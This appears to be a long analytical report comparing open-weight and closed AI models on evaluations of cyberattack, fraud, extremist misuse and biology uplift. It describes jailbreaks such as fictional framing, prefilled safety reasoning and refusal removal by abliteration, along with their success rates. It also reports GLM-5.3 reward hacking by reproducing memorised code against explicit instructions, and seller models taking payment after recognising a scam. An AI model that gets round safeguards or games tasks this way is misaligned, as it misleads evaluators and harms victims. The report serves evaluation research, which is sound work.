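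Open-weight agents may not trail closed models at all on some kinds of work. The security company A Security built web applications with planted flaws and ran seven models inside its own four-agent scaffold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, ahead of every closed model in the test. Each application had 14 flaws, so DeepSeek found 13, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both scored 86%, found 12. The closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, which leaves out Claude Mythos. The test is good evidence that a cheap open-weight model in a purpose-built scaffold can find planted flaws in web applications about as well as several commercial models, but it reveals little about how far open-weight models are from the frontier.

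Four to seven months therefore remains a reasonable estimate of how far the best open-weight models trail closed models on tests like AISI's. But these tests all leave out several features of real networks, and the lag could be different on a more realistic one.

### What cyber ranges leave out

An agent in The Last Ones starts with network access and faces no defenders, defensive software or penalties for raising alarms, as on AISI's other ranges of that time. The designers also built a route through the network, though the agent may not know it, whereas in a real company a particular attack may be impossible.

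Open-weight and closed models face the same simplified network, so these omissions distort the lag only if defences would hamper one kind of model more than the other. Defences would probably hamper open-weight models more, because a weaker agent makes more failed attempts before it finds something that works, and on a monitored network each failed attempt is a chance for someone to notice. K3's nine incomplete runs had no consequences on the range, but against a real company the first of them could have ended the attack for good. Open-weight models would therefore probably be further behind on defended networks than on The Last Ones.

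A little evidence comes from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested nine American and nine Chinese models, partly on how far they could get through a defended network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end. Booz Allen gave the models no scaffold beyond a machine on which to issue commands one at a time. The result therefore understates what any of them could do with better software around it, and the defences may not be the reason the others failed.

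AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

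| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on the machines |
| People or AI responding to alarms | None | None |
| Best closed result | 7 of 10 runs (by August 2026) | Every completed run |
| Open-weight result | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 runs | AISI has published none |

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that it had outperformed every other model on The Last Ones. A near-perfect score on a range with a planted route is therefore weak evidence that a model can break into a hardened network. An open-weight model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol on The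 Last Ones might still be unable to solve Zero Energy.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on tasks against real software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. The best closed models have improved a lot at this kind of work, which the older tests don't measure.

Zero Energy is a simulation, and AISI had reservations about it, according to Help Net Security. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features, which didn't work well in the simulation, and a badly configured router gave the models easier access to protected services than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable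 security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to six months would mean a comparable open-weight model between January and March 2027. It could easily arrive later, because the lag estimate comes from older and easier tests, and Astra was an unusually large jump that open-weight developers may need longer to match. AISI plans to test models from other companies, and running an open-weight model on Zero Energy would give the first direct measurement of how far such models trail on a hardened network.

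## What did the tests of GLM-5.3 find, and where do they differ?

AISI left open whether open-weight models would make the jump in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, is good evidence that they can. Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular each tested it and found it unusually capable for an open-weight model, but their scores range from 4% to 84.5%, mainly because they defined success differently.

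### Z.ai's announcement and the two-week delay

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The title of Z.ai's announcement, as given by noze, describes the model's cyber capabilities as "emergent", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

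Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored below those two models but above the others Z.ai tested. According to Z.ai's model card, the ExploitBench agent used Claude Code as its scaffold, with at most 300 rounds per task and no web tools. The agent could reach only a few approved sites for installing basic software, so it couldn't look up the answers.

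The CyberGym score is a smaller advance than it appears. Tencent had already reported 84.8% for the older GLM-5.2 using its own scaffold, so a better scaffold had raised the score as much as Z.ai's new training did. Developers also have strong reasons to train for well-known benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* describes a mild form of this as standard across much of the industry, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks where they trail. It doesn't claim that Z.ai did this to the point of damaging the model.

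Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls these guardrails temporary and contrasts them with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable models for security work.

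Z.ai also described three kinds of protection, according to an August news report by Baptista and Chen: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy. Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It published them before the end of August. It also released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters.

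Two weeks is long enough to find serious faults in a model, but too short for software companies worldwide to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit. Defenders got a longer head start with Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had made available to trusted organisations since April. Anthropic says those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai claims more than 2,400 for its GLM models, and both figures are the companies' own counts.

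### CAISI's estimate of four months

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models.

CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, had matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The estimate therefore implies that Z.ai caught up with the April jump in capability in a single new version, without a new base model. An overall lag can hide a weakness in a particular skill, so separate tests of building exploits and carrying out long attacks are useful.

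### How Anthropic tested exploit building

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report published on 29 September, compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its capabilities. All the tests ran in isolated environments.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The gap is too small to show which model is better, since two equally good models would differ by six or more over half the time by chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

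Anthropic also used an internal benchmark, Binary Exploitation, with 100 randomly selected tasks from open-source projects. A model succeeds if it takes full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic interprets the step up from zero as crossing a threshold. Four successes on this benchmark alone would be weak evidence for that. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally capable and had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about 6% of the time. The 50 exploits on ExploitBench make the case much stronger.

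In other tests, Anthropic's researchers worked alongside the model. One researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a local copy of a popular web browser for a day and personally spent less than an hour on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Kumari reports that the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices.

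Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash the easier job of building an attack from two Chrome flaws that were already public. The model succeeded after working for eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Its work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

The browser session is better evidence of real ability than the benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But sessions like these are individual cases and don't give a success rate. The people involved were also professional security researchers, who know which targets are promising and when an agent is wasting time. Twenty minutes of their attention may be more useful than a novice's whole week, so the sessions show what GLM-5.3 adds for an expert but don't measure how much it would help a novice.

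### How often the safeguards failed

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The range covers three different conditions, which ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* separates:

| Condition | Share of tests in which the model took part in harmful work |
|---|---|
| A prompt that presents the task as a fictional security exercise | 64% |
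| Part of the model's safety reasoning written for it in advance | 92% |
| A refusal-removed version | 100% |

ITmedia warns against reading the last figure as a 100% failure rate for the model Z.ai published. Only the first two rows describe that model.

None of the attacks worked on Claude with its safeguards on. For the fictional exercise, this fairly compares what a misuser gets from each product, but it doesn't show whether Claude's training or the filters around it stopped the attack. The version with refusals removed has no Claude equivalent, because outsiders can't alter Claude's weights.

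The published GLM-5.3 refuses openly harmful requests, and Tom's Hardware reports that its refusal rate was similar to those of Anthropic's models. Z.ai's training therefore produced ordinary refusals, but light pressure was enough to overcome them. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious requests but never refused an exploit task.

### What removing the refusals cost

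Anthropic made its own version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed, using a method called abliteration. According to ITmedia, the altered model refused about 3% of harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 2% in HarmBench and 12% in StrongREJECT, which are three standard test sets. Tom's Hardware gives one figure per model, 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Flash. ITmedia's three figures average just under 6%, so the two accounts probably describe the same results.

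Reports differ on the cost. ITmedia reports about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth around $4,400. Tom's Hardware attributes the same amount to Flash, the smaller model, while Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. The two sums may be for different models, but a small criminal group could afford either.

The altered model did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and scored only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests. The effect on an attacker depends on whether that loss is relative or in percentage points. A relative loss of 3% would hardly matter, but a loss of three percentage points would remove a quarter of the successes on a test where the model succeeds 12% of the time. In either case, most of the capability remains, so Anthropic's capability scores are a reasonable guide to what a user could do with the altered model.

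### What Irregular found on long attacks

The press reported Irregular's evaluation on 30 October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular tested the officially released weights in 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents. In each, the agent had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures.

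GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's earlier test. In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 used its access to one application to reach internal services, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts when they broke. Irregular had not altered the model, which refused nothing.

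The best closed models do much better on this kind of work. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another result of 12 out of 12. The scenario sets differed, but the difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain a gap between 23% and 90%.

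Irregular had seen the same kind of progress earlier in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 matches a model from that period, its lag on long attacks could be up to eight months. That is consistent with CAISI's figure of four months, but the lag could also be longer than the one on exploit building.

### Why the scores don't line up

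| Test and tester | What counts as success | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (Z.ai) | Reproducing a known vulnerability | 84.5% of tasks | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower |
| ExploitBench (Z.ai) | Each capability gained on the way to an exploit | Third among the models Z.ai tested | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher |
| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | A complete exploit | 12% of attempts | Mythos Preview, 14% |
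| Binary Exploitation (Anthropic) | Full control of a program's execution | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview, 6% |
| Multi-stage scenarios (Irregular) | A whole attack, completed at least once | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a separate test |

The scores fall as the definition of success gets stricter. To succeed on CyberGym, an agent must prove that a flaw exists, usually by causing a crash. Most crashes don't lead to a confirmed vulnerability. When the CyberGym study used agents to look for new flaws, they produced 759 crashes, and manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or one for every 84 crashes, as noze points out. Turning a confirmed vulnerability into an attack takes more work.

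ExploitBench's 41 tasks can be scored by counting milestones on the way to an exploit or by counting only finished exploits, and the two methods give quite different results. The 32% that NIST reported for Kimi K3 counts milestones, and K3 would have scored zero if only finished exploits counted. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 also counts milestones, while Anthropic's 12% counts only finished exploits, so the two companies could both be right.

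Z.ai's method of combining runs also raises GLM-5.3's score. Z.ai tested the model over three revisions and credited it with every capability it showed in any of them. Suppose a task has five milestones, and a model reaches the first two in one run, the first three in another and only the first in the last. Its average is two milestones out of five, or 40%, but combining the runs gives three out of five, or 60%. The share of finished exploits is zero, because no run reaches all five milestones.

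Counting successful attempts can also give a very different result from counting solved tasks. Anthropic's 410 attempts amount to ten for each of the 41 tasks. Fifty successes could mean that GLM-5.3 solved five tasks every time and the rest never, or that it solved all 41 at least once. Irregular counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, which would give a score of 12% in the first case and 100% in the second. The second case would be much more useful to an attacker who needs to break one particular program. Publishing the number of successes for each task would show which case is closer to the truth.

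The tests also use different scaffolds and budgets, so the safest comparisons are between models within one test. Those comparisons are reasonably consistent across tests. GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but far behind GPT-6 Astra at running a whole attack.

### What cheating does to a score

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find, then examined how the model reached its answers. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that can reproduce the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the change is dangerous.

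This broke no rule in that test, but it makes the score hard to interpret. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. If s is the measured success rate and m is the share of successes in which memory played a part, then the success rate without memory lies between two limits:

s × (1 − m) ≤ success rate without memory ≤ s

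The lower limit applies if every run that used memory would have failed without it, and the upper limit if none would have. If a model finds half of the planted flaws and m is 80%, its rate on unfamiliar code could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The range is this wide because reviewers can tell from a transcript that memory contributed, but not what the model would have done without it. An evaluator can measure the rate on unfamiliar code directly by planting flaws in private code, or in code written after the model's training ended.

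Irregular then explicitly told the model not to output code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway, and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward by breaking the task's rules. An evaluator who checks only the final answers would record these runs as successes.

Memorized training data inflates some of GLM-5.3's results more than others. CyberGym and ExploitBench both use known vulnerabilities in public code, and the model's training data may have included the code, the fixes or even a published exploit. Z.ai's list of approved websites kept the agent from looking up answers during the test, but, as Irregular points out, cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Anthropic's browser session largely avoids this problem because the vulnerabilities were new.

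Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is probably less distorted than either model's score alone, unless one of them had seen much more of the test material. Remembered code can also help someone attack a machine with out-of-date software, because the differences between the old version and the repaired one point to the flaw. It helps much less with a flaw that nobody has repaired yet.

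For a company that wants to use GLM-5.3 to defend its own systems, the model's failure to obey the ban on quoting code may matter more than its inflated score. An agent that ignores that ban might also ignore limits on which machines it is allowed to access. Irregular advises operators to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its results.

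### Is Anthropic's warning credible?

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so a finding by Anthropic that GLM-5.3 is dangerous and its own models are safe deserves suspicion. Tom's Hardware points to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and its calls for regulation. It also suggests, in what it calls speculation, that closed laboratories may be turning against open weights because they are losing customers to cheaper models.

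The capability findings hold up well against this objection. CAISI, a government body, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, and Irregular, using different tasks, recorded its best open-weight result with GLM-5.3. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the model's capabilities. The comparison of safeguards requires more trust in Anthropic, which chose the attacks and ran them on its own products. Irregular recorded no refusals from GLM-5.3, which supports the finding that its safeguards are weak but is not evidence that Claude's are strong. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the GLM-5.3 half of the comparison on the same weights.

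Tom's Hardware also objects that Anthropic's result is unsurprising because copies of open-weight models with their refusals removed are common on Hugging Face. That is a fair criticism of the result's novelty, but the availability of these copies increases the risk, since attackers can download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. Anthropic's contribution was to measure how much capability a model this strong keeps after its refusals are removed. Copies altered by other people may have lost more capability.

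The most practical objection is the cost of hardware. Tom's Hardware says the weights need 306 GB of memory, and estimates that generating 100 million tokens on a rented server with eight H200 processors would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422. It concludes that cost may be the biggest obstacle for an attacker.

The memory figure seems to belong to Flash, whose 320 billion parameters take about 320 GB at 8 bits each. The full GLM-5.3 needs about 700 GB at that precision, so on memory the objection is stronger than Tom's Hardware makes it. The full model still fits on the eight-processor server.

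The cost estimate, however, is much too high for an agent. It assumes that the model writes all 100 million tokens in sequence at 100 a second, but an agent mostly rereads old text, which a server processes far faster than it writes new text. In the earlier 100-turn example, the model wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. At that ratio, the writing in a 100-million-token job takes under an hour and a half. Anthropic's session with Flash, which Tom's Hardware itself estimates at 100 to 300 million tokens, took eight hours in all. Eight hours on the rented server cost about $243. A private server might well be slower than Z.ai's, but even at a third of the speed the bill would be around $730.

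A criminal group could therefore afford to run GLM-5.3 on a rented server, just as it could afford to run Kimi K3. For a lone beginner, lack of skill is probably a greater obstacle than cost, and none of the four evaluations measured how far GLM-5.3 makes up for it.

Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times. In August it argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control those tools. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in. Refusals strict enough to stop the attacks in Anthropic's tests might also have stopped that investigation.

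## What do tests on fraud, terrorism and biology show?

A program can check whether a hacking agent got into the target machine. Fraud and terrorism are harder to test safely because they depend on how people behave, and biology is harder because it depends on physical materials. Most tests in these three fields ask a model for text and grade what it writes. They are fairly good evidence of whether a model is willing to help, but weaker evidence of what an agent could do.

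### How AISI tested fraud

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) built "long-form tasks", in which 12 prompts follow a crime from start to finish. The AISI team chose romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer money. It divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote an opening request and a follow-up for each stage. Police and policy specialists checked the scenarios.

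Each task came in versions for an amateur, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. The prompts either stated a criminal purpose or gave an innocent one, such as security research. They stayed the same whatever the model answered, which makes models easy to compare. However, a real fraudster who got a vague reply would press for more.

GPT-4.1 graded the responses on two scales from 1 to 6. Actionability measures how ready the material is to use. Level 2 is generic information, level 4 is material that can be used immediately, and levels 5 and 6 are tools that carry out tasks. Information access measures how much the response adds to a web search. Level 2 is no better than basic search results, and level 4 is detailed guidance that includes troubleshooting. Experts judged what a search would find, but nobody ran the searches.

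The study covered 14 models and more than 20,000 combinations of prompt and settings. Responses scored 1 or 2 on actionability 88.5% of the time and on information access 67.5% of the time. An innocent purpose raised the average score by 0.86 levels on actionability and 1.20 on information access. Simple jailbreaks in the system prompt made no measurable difference.

### Where the ready-to-use answers came from

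*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, AISI's summary of the study, says that 5% to 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and that these came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures support a weaker claim. Two of the 14 models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small with refusals removed.

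| Responses scoring 4 or more | All models | The two refusal-removed models | The other 12 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 5.6% | 22.5% | about 4.4% |
| Information access | 7.5% | 10.7% | about 7.3% |

The last column is calculated from the number of model settings tested. Mai and colleagues tested some models at several reasoning settings and ran each setting through 54 task variants (nine scenarios, two framings and three jailbreak conditions). The 1,674 tasks therefore cover 31 model settings, two of which (6.5%) are refusal-removed models. On actionability, 22.5% of these models' responses scored 4 or more, compared with 5.6% of all responses, so they produced about a quarter of the responses that scored that high (22.5% × 6.5% ÷ 5.6%). On information access, their share is less than a tenth.

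The refusal-removed models produced ready-to-use material about five times as often as the others, but most of that material came from models that still had their safeguards. Adding the two ordinary open-weight Mistral models still doesn't support the summary's claim, because nearly two-thirds of their responses would have had to score 4 or more to supply the rest. Mistral Medium, a closed-weight model, had the highest predicted score for information access.

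The refusal-removed models still showed traces of their safety training. When prompted for realistic backstories for dating profiles, one model wrote them but also advised the user to be honest and not to create a fake persona. The response scored 4 for actionability.

### Is willingness all that matters?

AISI concludes from the study that safety alignment, not capability, determines misuse risk, because larger and newer models didn't give more help. That reasonably describes the test, but both models with their refusals removed were small (8 billion and 24 billion parameters). The most capable models all had their safeguards, so the study can't show how much help a capable model would give without them.

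The summary also reports no upward trend from extended reasoning. But among the six reasoning models, Mai and colleagues found that responses with more reasoning scored higher on both scales. The reasoning may not have improved the answers, since a model that refuses may simply stop reasoning sooner, but the result still casts some doubt on the claim that capability is irrelevant.

Squire (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a more recent fraud test, reported in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. Ten models each played an online seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The prompt described the seller's job without a jailbreak or the word "scam". A second copy of the same model played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to wary. Squire scored each conversation by what happened to the buyer's money. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200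 conversations (61%).

| Model (120 conversations each) | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

In the few conversations not shown, the buyer left or the two sides reached no agreement. A test that counted only refusals and warnings would rate Opus 5.5 as hardly safer than GLM-5.3, although buyers lost money a quarter as often with Opus 5.5. In 133 conversations, the model acting as the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway.

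Squire writes that "capability is not the constraint; willingness is". The evidence supports this for a conversation that usually ends in three or four turns. However, the 61% figure is weak evidence about human victims, because Squire's prompts told the buyers that they wanted the furniture and were in a simulation. Squire also used one model for both roles, so a persuasive seller can't be distinguished from a gullible buyer.

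Agentic tasks are different because going along with a request is only the start:

chance of success = chance that the model goes along × chance that it completes the task if it does

Nearly any current model can write a plausible message to a buyer, so differences in willingness decide the outcome. On AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't interfere, but it finished only one run in ten. Removing its refusals could hardly have improved that result, though greater capability could have. Even in the fraud study, scores of 5 and 6 were rare, which Mai and colleagues attribute to a lack of capability, since those levels required a model to carry out tasks by itself. AISI's claim therefore holds for written help with fraud but not for long tasks with tools.

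### The counter-terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives pilot results for a benchmark of terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. The non-profit put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up, jailbreak or tools. Some prompts included a harmful purpose, some included no purpose, and some were worded as if from a researcher.

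The benchmark counts a response as "uplift" if it offers more than a comparable web search would find, so it doesn't measure what people achieve with the response. By this standard, about a third of responses gave usable uplift. Models fully refused 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then supplied the content. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

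Two of the 27 were refusal-removed versions of open-weight models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism also tested the standard versions, but its announcement gives no separate figures for them. The nearest comparison is with the rest of the models. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the other 25 gave something other than a full refusal about 39% of the time:

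(27 × 43% − 89% − 100%) ÷ 25 ≈ 39%

Models varied widely around that average. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, with MiniMax, another open-weight model, close behind. Developers of open-weight models can evidently train them to refuse about as well as closed models do, at least for single questions. But Falcon3's ranking applies only to the published version.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because a real user could rephrase a question or keep asking. That is reasonable for how often models will give written help, but not for how often attacks will occur, since an attack also requires materials, skill and a person prepared to carry it out. The pilot didn't test whether an agent could take over any of the practical work.

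### Why a good answer may fail in the laboratory

The same gap between text and action applies to biology tests. A correct written protocol can still fail if the user contaminates a sample or can't tell why an experiment has gone wrong. The work takes manual skill and judgement about what can be seen at the bench, and the model has that information only if the user notices and describes it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out two further problems with benchmarks. Novices may not know how to get expert-level answers out of a model, and they may fail to apply those answers over a long, complicated task. The study randomised novices to do practical laboratory work with or without access to AI models. Those with access were not significantly more likely to complete the whole set of tasks, even though such models outperform experts on many written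 tests. The models dated from mid-2025, so current ones could have a larger effect, but the result is a strong reason not to treat a high written score as a measure of laboratory skill.

Tests of open-weight models still rely heavily on written answers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) mostly tests knowledge and experimental design, and lets the model use tools in only a few tests. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 are even weaker evidence of laboratory ability, because CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

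### Biology tests that use agents

At least two agentic biology benchmarks from 2026 include open-weight models. The one designed to measure misuse risk is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). Agents write and run code for three molecular biology tasks, and a program checks the results. The open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 each scored about 64% on average, compared with 25% for biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a closed model, scored 91%. All three models rarely refused, but several other closed models refused one task entirely.

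The human score is probably too low. Liu and colleagues note that framing every task as a coding problem favours agents, and that biologists would normally use specialised design software for some of the tasks. The biologists also worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert with an agent could do.

The researchers tested one task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which completed a routine procedure in all three attempts. A person set up the equipment and returned error messages to the model. This is evidence that some of an agent's work can carry over from the computer to the laboratory, but the test covered one standard procedure and used a closed model. The researchers did not test either open-weight model in a laboratory.

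The other benchmark, *BioAgent Bench* (2026), uses harmless data-analysis tasks. The best open-weight models often built workable analyses, but they were less consistent than the leading closed models and more often failed to deliver the final file. The paper suggests that this is partly because they plan and recover from errors less well, not only because they lack biological knowledge. Open-weight agents have shown the same weakness on long tasks in cyberattack tests.

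In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) studied when biology agents refuse tasks. They tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold, all using closed models, but the results matter for self-hosting because most refusals came from the providers' filters, which a self-hosted model lacks. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of tasks adapted from legitimate published research, while the model itself refused only 4%. Self-hosting may remove less protection than those figures suggest, because the filters reacted largely to alarming words. Most of the combinations refused legitimate research more often than tasks that concealed a real hazard.

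### More tests of conversation than of action

Most published misuse tests outside cyberattack measure what a model writes, and the existing agentic tests are small or cover only part of the work. Conclusions about self-hosted agents in these fields are therefore less certain. Tests of written answers can overstate or understate what an agent would do, because it may fail at a task it can describe perfectly or carry out one it would refuse to discuss.

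*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) was the earliest work to connect a refusal-removed open-weight model to a scaffold. It found that even the unaltered model, given tools, completed 18 of 28 harmful tasks that it had refused in a chat. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) reports a similar contrast in biology. Two agentic systems complied with requests in all ten categories tested, while three closed chat models mostly refused. The agents and the chat models are different products, so the scaffold may not be the only cause, but refusal rates in a chat don't reliably predict how an agent will behave.

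### What a sound test of fraud would need

Fraud is a good candidate for a better test because evaluators can simulate most of it on a computer. Squire's study covers the conversation but not the listing, the seller's account or the movement of money. These may be the harder parts. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each, so one $35 payment would pay for about 2,300 of them. At that price, a fraudster's income depends mainly on reaching enough people, keeping accounts open and getting the money out.

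A fuller test would give the agent a simulated marketplace where it must open accounts and find victims. The marketplace would suspend suspicious accounts, as real ones do. Payments would go through a simulated bank that can delay, block or reverse them, and the score would be the money the agent still holds at the end. *ScamWorld* (2026), which tests agents as victims of fraud, shows how to record such outcomes reliably. It uses the website's event log, rather than the agent's own report, to determine whether the agent did what the scammer wanted.

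The simulated victims should all run on one fixed model, so that any change in the score comes from the agent being tested. Many of them should ignore the message or report it. Evaluators would need to compare the victims' behaviour with records of real fraud, because victims who are too trusting would make every agent look dangerous. Running each open-weight model both as published and with its refusals removed would distinguish what it is willing to do from what it is able to do.

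Finally, the test needs a human baseline. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared how well an AI agent and a human operative built trust over seven days with participants who didn't expect to be talking to an AI. A fraud test could give people the same accounts, simulated victims and working hours as the agent, and have some work alone and others use the agent. If the agent took $500 in a week, evaluators would need to know whether a person working alone would have taken $50 or $5,000.

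## How can a developer test for the worst case before releasing weights?

Because users can retrain an open-weight model, a test before release has to cover the most harmful version that a capable adversary could make from it. OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer privately retrains its own model to be as harmful as possible and then measures what it can do. Testing a model without this retraining can miss a lot. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the model OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert level of about 20%.

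### The adversary OpenAI simulated

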